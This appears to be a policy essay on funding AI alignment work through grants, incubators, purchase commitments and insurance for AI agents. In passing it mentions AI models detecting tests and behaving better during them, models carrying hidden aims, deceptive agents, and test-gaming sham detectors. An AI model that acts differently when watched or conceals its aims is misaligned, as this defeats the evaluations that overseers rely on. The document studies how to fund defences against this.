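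Katzman was writing about the pollution insurance market, which had just collapsed. American laws passed in 1976 and 1980 required companies that handled hazardous waste to prove they could pay for any damage it caused, and many planned to meet this requirement with insurance. By 1983 at least a dozen insurers covered gradual pollution, such as chemicals seeping into a water supply for years. By the end of 1984 only about eight pollution insurers remained worldwide, and most of them covered small sites such as petrol stations. By the summer of 1986 only one still covered gradual pollution. The law had created demand for insurance that almost no insurer would sell, and Congress twice had to postpone the insurance requirement. Katzman hoped that specialists would learn to assess these risks and that the market would recover.

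Some AI accidents, such as deleted files and leaked passwords, are frequent, and companies can count them much as Hartford counted cracked plates. A business that prevents such accidents could be as sound as Hartford's. The break-in at Hugging Face may also affect AI developers as Three Mile Island affected nuclear operators. Both events frightened their industries, though neither was the worst that could happen. Embedded evaluators could become something like the operators' inspection teams. But nuclear operators knew roughly what they were trying to prevent, and each faced heavy losses if a competitor failed.

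Engineers in the older industries could also cause the failure they feared without hurting anyone. They crashed cars with dummies inside, and they tested boilers with cold water instead of steam, so that a boiler that failed would leak rather than explode. The boiler test works because a boiler behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Researchers who test AI models can't rely on that, since a model may detect the test and behave better during it.

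## Public and philanthropic incentives for safety research

Governments and donors can pay for safety work that customers won't buy. With push funding, such as grants or early investments, they pay before results exist and lose the money if the work fails. With pull funding, such as prizes or commitments to buy a product, they promise to pay for results, so researchers and their investors bear the cost of failure. Liability and insurance can also make carelessness expensive at little cost to taxpayers, but only for harms that a company or its insurer could pay for.

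### Britain's Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, AI companies and foundations. In *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised grants of up to £1 million for researchers, up to £5 million of cloud computing from Amazon, and venture capital from private investors for companies working on alignment.

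The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to write full proposals and funded 60 of them, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new backers including OpenAI and Microsoft had helped raise the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The £27 million is roughly a quarter of what Goodfire raised from investors in February 2026.

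Grants suit findings that anyone can use, which Arrow expected companies to neglect. The three projects in the institute's announcement fit this well, because it's hard to see what a company could sell from any of them yet. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and whether it helps to make a system forget things. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

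Taxpayers and donors bear most of the risk, but recipients bear some. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after a recipient has reported on its progress, and will consider paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A university can easily wait a month for its money, but a startup that is nearly out of cash may not be able to.

A grantmaker can also choose badly, because applicants know more than it does about their chances of success. Its choice may not be fully independent. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, although the institute says expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the proposals. Nothing suggests anyone abused these positions, but a proposal to investigate OpenAI's own models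 would test whether the selection is independent.

Another risk is that the funding stops. The institute said it would open another round in the summer of 2026, but later announced on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year. It expects to offer more academic grants, but these presumably won't help many startups.

No venture capital investment made through the Alignment Project appears to be on public record, though there may have been some, since early investments often go unannounced. In August 2025 the institute said in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that for-profit applicants might receive investment in exchange for shares, and that details such as the timing of offers would follow. A year later the project's website still listed venture capital among the benefits for recipients, but didn't name a company that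 had received any.

The government is offering introductions to private investors. Even if this works as planned, the investors will choose the companies, take the losses and keep the profits. The introductions could help good teams that investors have overlooked, but they won't help a team whose research could never earn a venture fund's return.

### What small grants did for energy startups

American energy startups provide much better evidence on push funding. Through the Small Business Innovation Research programme, federal agencies give small companies a first grant of about $150,000 to show that an idea works. Winners can then apply for a second grant of about $1 million. The government takes no shares in the companies.

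*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) estimates the effect of Department of Energy grants by comparing applicants ranked just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. Comparing all winners with all losers would reveal little about the grants' effect, because officials try to pick the better companies. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would get money, and a separate office then decided how many to fund. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 awards. Companies just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, so if those above it do better afterwards, the grant is probably the reason.

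The first grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19% in Howell's draft of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). If each grant cost $150,000 and raised the chance by nine percentage points, the government spent about $1.7 million for each additional company that attracted venture investors. Howell's later report, *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), covers more than 4,500 companies that applied between 1995 and 2013. Winning a grant increased a company's employment by about 19% and its revenue by about 15%. Winners' patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, rose by about 250%.

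The second, much larger grant had almost no effect beyond some additional patents. In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell attributes this partly to which companies applied. Almost 40% of first-round winners didn't apply for the second grant, and many of those had already raised venture capital. The rules excluded companies that had changed their business strategy or were majority-owned by investors. An alignment funder that copied those rules would turn away a startup that had stopped selling deception tests because models had learned to recognise them.

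Howell concludes that governments should give more small, one-off grants to young companies and fewer large ones, according to NYU Stern's *SBIR Grants Boost Successful Outcomes for Clean-Energy Startups*. Each of a company's earlier awards reduced the next one's effect on its patents by about 20%. The grants had no measurable effect on companies working on coal and natural gas, which probably had less trouble raising money elsewhere.

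Grant winners seem to have benefited from the money rather than the approval that came with it. Santoleri and colleagues found the same in a European programme, where companies that received a mark of quality but no money did no better than they would have without it. This is a bad sign for the Alignment Project's venture strand if it gives startups only an official introduction.

Howell measured growth, patents and investment, but not whether energy became any cleaner. An alignment funder could make the same sort of grants and see its startups raise plenty of venture capital by moving to products that had little to do with alignment. It would have to check separately whether they were still working on the original problem. Investors and founders also told Howell that applying for a small grant could occupy one or two employees for two months, and most applicants don't receive one.

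How specific a funder's request is also matters. The US Air Force used to ask for specific things, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force needed. Howell and her co-authors found that winning an open competition made a company more likely to sell its technology to the military, raise venture capital and obtain patents. Winning a specific competition had no measurable effect. Alignment funders often don't know what they need either, so they have good reason to leave some competitions open.

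Governments sometimes subsidise the investors instead. Most American states have offered tax credits to angel investors, wealthy individuals who put their own money into young companies. Taxpayers share the risk, but the investors still choose the companies. The credits increased the number of these investments by about 18%, yet Howell and her colleagues found no increase in new high-tech companies or jobs. Some of the money went to deals that would have happened anyway. Professional investors mostly ignored the credits because their returns depend on a few enormous successes, so smaller losses on failed investments matter little. A tax credit for investing in alignment startups would probably have the same weakness.

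Private funding may also change how findings are used and shared. When federal funding for university researchers fell, their chance of founding a high-tech startup nearly halved and their chance of appearing as inventors on a patent doubled. They also published less, especially basic research. These changes happened partly because companies replaced some of the lost funding and kept more of the results for themselves. This supports giving grants for alignment research that every developer should be able to use, even when a company is willing to pay for it.

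### Incubators, and funding that waits for a decision

Incubators try to get more promising companies started by training groups of would-be founders for a few months and introducing them to customers and investors. The programme's backers risk a fairly small sum on each team, and the founders give up their time and often a salary.

Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* mentions four programmes of roughly this kind. Seldon Lab takes in groups of AI safety startups in San Francisco. Catalyze Impact helps people set up new AI safety organisations. Entrepreneur First, an investor that often backs people before they have a company, runs def/acc (short for "defensive acceleration") for founders building protective technologies. 5050, run by the venture firm that led the investment in Apollo Research, helps scientists and engineers become founders.

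An incubator can push a team into a legal form it might not have chosen. Luthien, which is developing products for AI coding agents, began as a nonprofit and announced its conversion to a public benefit corporation while taking part in Seldon Lab's second programme, from January to April 2026. Seldon Lab required a for-profit structure. Luthien was also still waiting for the American tax authorities to let donors deduct their gifts, and it thought grants came too slowly for a market where companies were quickly adopting coding agents.

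Luthien's founders hold shares with seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders can outvote the other shareholders as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects Luthien's mission from investors, but only while the founders care about it. The charter also allows an outside body to appoint a director to guard the mission. Luthien has put off that appointment without setting a date. It says it dealt with each of its earlier donors individually.

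Whether or not Luthien chose well, Seldon Lab's rule requires a team to become a company before it finds out whether it has anything to sell. Hobbhahn's proposal would let the team find out first, using exploration money that later becomes either shares or a donation.

Suppose a funder gives 20 teams $100,000 each on those terms, and eight of them start companies. It gets 2% of each company, which later investors dilute to 1%. To recover its $2 million, it needs those eight companies to sell for $200 million in total, and to triple its money it needs $600 million. The other 12 teams bring in nothing, however useful their research is. A venture fund would therefore have a strong reason to talk founders out of starting charities. A donor would be a better source of this money because it could put any profits into the next group of teams and would not need the programme to pay for itself.

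### Buying a vaccine before it is ready

Pull funding lets a funder leave the choice of team to people who know more. A prize pays once for a result, which suits research findings because the winner can publish them and still get paid. An advance purchase commitment is a promise to help pay for a product if someone makes it and customers want it.

The best-known example is the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that the World Health Organization estimated was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Poor countries could not pay much for a vaccine. A manufacturer also had reason to fear that once it had built a factory, buyers would push the price down to little more than the cost of production. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to solve both problems. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*,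 describe how it worked:

1. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts and promised to charge no more than $3.50 a dose.
2. A manufacturer that promised a given share of the 200 million doses needed each year could claim the same share of the $1.5 billion.
3. It received that money as an additional payment on its first doses, but only as countries bought them.

GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, 15% of the need, which entitled each to $225 million. Linking the money to capacity mattered because, with a simple bonus per dose, a company without competitors could have built a small factory and collected the whole fund slowly.

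By 2020 the programme had supplied vaccines for more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and his co-authors, who helped design it, don't claim that the commitment caused all of this. When the donors made their pledge, one vaccine was already on sale in rich countries and versions suited to poor countries were in late trials. As a rough comparison, the researchers looked at the rotavirus vaccine, which the same organisation bought without such a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

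This is fairly good evidence that a commitment can get a nearly finished product to more people, but much weaker evidence that it can bring about an invention. Kremer and colleagues think more distant targets might do more good, but they expect politicians to prefer nearer ones. A company with a product almost ready will lobby for a commitment, and a minister would like to see results before leaving office.

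### An approved antibiotic that nobody bought

Antibiotics show what can happen when push funding is plentiful but pull funding is too small. Achaogen, a Californian company, spent about 15 years developing plazomicin, a drug for infections that resist other antibiotics. According to *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* (Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth), public agencies provided 26% of its funding, investors 71% and charities the rest. American regulators approved the drug in June 2018. Achaogen sold $0.8 million of it that year and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

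Achaogen's antibiotic plazomicin met regulators' requirements, but doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve. CIDRAP's *Antibiotic developer Melinta files for bankruptcy* (2019) explains that they do this so that bacteria don't become resistant to the new drugs too. Regulators had approved plazomicin only for complicated urinary infections in patients with few other options. It cost $945 a day, while colistin, an older drug, cost $56. Achaogen also had to pay for a sales force and for further studies that the regulators required. One of its executives later put the cost of regulatory commitments, monitoring and a test to guide doctors at $35 million.

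After Achaogen went bankrupt, companies in India and China bought the rights to its drug but have not sold it widely. The American government had put roughly $200 million into Achaogen, and patients got very little from it. Wells and colleagues warn that a single payment on approval might not have saved a company like this, because its costs peak in the years when it has hardly any sales.

Some alignment tools could have the same problem. An interpretability tool that developers reserve for testing, as Goodfire suggests, is like a last-resort antibiotic, because overuse could make it useless. A startup that charged for each use would earn almost nothing from such a tool. A government could instead pay the startup a fixed annual fee to keep the tool up to date and available, however seldom anyone used it.

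### A purchase commitment for an alignment tool

Suppose a government promises to pay for the first working tool that detects hidden aims in AI models. A startup thinks the tool would cost $20 million to develop, with a 20% chance of success. If the government paid immediately, the startup would need a promise of at least $100 million, because a 20% chance of $100 million is worth $20 million.

Success would take time, however, and investors want a return while they wait. The smallest payment that would persuade them is

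P = C(1 + r)^T/p

where C is the development cost, r the yearly return investors want, T the number of years until payment and p the chance of success. (This treats the whole cost as falling at the start.) With a 15% return and a five-year wait, P comes to about $201 million. If the tool would also earn $40 million from ordinary customers by then, the government could promise $161 million instead. But if investors saw a one in five chance that a future government would break the promise, and expected no other customers, they would want $251 million.

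The government would lose a $20 million grant four times out of five if it funded teams with a 20% chance of success, so such grants cost $100 million per success. Under the commitment, the government pays $201 million in five years, and only if the tool works. At the 3% discount rate used earlier for a government, that payment is worth about $173 million today. Grants are therefore cheaper if officials can find teams with a 20% chance, but the commitment is cheaper if they pick teams whose chance is below about 11.5%. The case for pull funding depends on how well grantmakers judge alignment research, which nobody has measured.

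All of this assumes the government can recognise a working tool. It can judge a vaccine by counting how many vaccinated people fall ill. To judge a detector of hidden aims, it would have to write a test, and somebody could build a tool that passes the test without detecting anything important.

Suppose such a sham costs $1 million to build and has a 5% chance of passing. The promised $201 million is worth $100 million to investors today, so the sham's chance of winning it is worth $5 million, for an expected profit of $4 million. The honest startup only breaks even. The government would have to promise more than about $255 million to make honest work more profitable, and that would still attract shams. If a sham were as likely to pass as an honest tool, no payment would be large enough. If a sham passed, the government would pay hundreds of millions for a useless tool that developers might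 then trust.

A better test would be harder to cheat. The government could secretly train dozens of models, give some of them hidden aims, and pay for a tool only if it identified the right ones. Each attempt would need new models, since a company that failed could otherwise learn from the results. This might work for aims that researchers know how to plant, but a tool might pass every round and still miss an aim that a much more capable model developed by itself, because that aim could look quite different inside the model.

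As another safeguard, countries in the vaccine programme paid part of the price. Kremer and colleagues note that this is especially useful for distant targets, because it stops donors from paying for products that meet the specification but that nobody wants. AI developers could likewise pay a share, which would keep out tools that were slow or constantly raised false alarms, but not tools that missed deception. Companies would also lobby over the test, since makers of monitors and makers of interpretability tools would each want a specification that favoured their own products.

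Purchase commitments therefore look most promising for the products that are better understood. A government could specify a tamper-evident record of which model ran on which chip, hire people to attack it, and pay the supplier if the attacks failed. It could do much the same for software with a mathematical proof of security. For work on hidden aims in AI models, it would do better to start with grants for the science of testing, since any purchase commitment would depend on the results.

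### How insurance for AI agents works

Insurance can put a price on the risk of liability. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) hopes to build a business on this. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and planned to combine insurance, audits and certification.

To be certified under AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, a company has to put its agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations, modelled on past failures. Insurers use the results to estimate how often the agents will go wrong. They can then cover losses that ordinary policies may leave out, such as when an agent gives a customer false information. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became the first company to offer voice agents with this cover, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent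 insurance* (2026).

If fixing an agent's faults costs $50,000 and lowers the premium by $80,000, a company will fix them even if it cares nothing about the people the agent might harm. Buyers also have some reason to trust the certificate, because the insurer loses money if the tests are poor. AIUC's incentives are more mixed, since it wants many companies to pass. The arrangement is probably sound as long as the insurers can see from their claims whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

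Insurers bear losses up to a policy's limit. The company pays for losses above that, and victims bear whatever it can't pay. A policy's exclusions therefore matter as much as its coverage. AIUC's announcement lists the risks that its tests address, including invented answers, leaked data and unauthorised actions, but a customer would have to read the policy to learn its limits and exclusions. Another insurer, Armilla, which also tests models before insuring them, won't cover medical diagnosis or mental health applications, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Munich Re covers both the companies that design models and those that use them.

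Older kinds of policy are moving the other way. Until recently most did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered losses it caused. Insurers call this silent cover. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) reports that by August 2026 insurers were quickly adding broad AI exclusions at renewal. The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which applies to any "use, deployment, or development" of AI, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. The law firm Fenwick notes that some insurers have clarified what they cover while others have withdrawn cover.

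AIUC claimed in a July 2026 report, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI was still silent, meaning that policies neither expressly covered nor excluded it. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reported that some people in the industry thought such warnings were overblown and helped to sell new policies, which AIUC does sell. But silent cover is bad for safety whatever its exact share, because an insurer that hasn't thought about AI charges careful and careless users the same. An exclusion at least leaves a company to pay for its own mistakes or buy cover from someone who will inspect its agents. The courts have added to the pressure. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, and Google faces a claim for at least $110 million over allegedly defamatory AI summaries.

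However, an agent could hold a certificate based on past failures and still be the first to fail in an entirely new way. Insurers will correct the tests after they have paid some claims, which is soon enough for errors like invented discounts but too late for a catastrophe.

### Why catastrophes are hard to insure

Insurers can cover many accidents cheaply if the accidents are unrelated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $10 million loss caused by an AI agent. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, $200 million will cover the claims in more than 99% of years.

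Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that a single flaw in it makes every agent fail at once. The expected claims are still $100 million a year, but in the bad year the insurer owes $10 billion, so it needs access to 50 times as much money as when the losses were independent. If investors want 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must charge each company about $600,000 instead of $110,000. A company whose expected loss is $100,000 would probably not buy the policy. The insurer would either exclude such failures or cap what it pays for them.

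The AIUC report estimates the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, and says the wider economic damage could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover and businesses lost confidence in AI. Deloitte expects insurers worldwide to collect at most $4.8 billion a year in AI premiums by 2032. At that rate, covering the direct damage would take about 21 years of premiums, even with no other claims or expenses. Insurers would also have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on.

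A government could agree to cover losses above what private insurers can bear, as Congress once did for nuclear reactors. Victims would be more certain of compensation, but taxpayers would take on the risk. Developers would also become less careful if they got this protection free. The government could instead charge each developer a fee that rose with the danger of its models, and spend the money on alignment research. Like private insurers, it would have to judge how dangerous each model is, but it could require developers to let its inspectors in, and it would not go bankrupt if it set the first few fees wrong.
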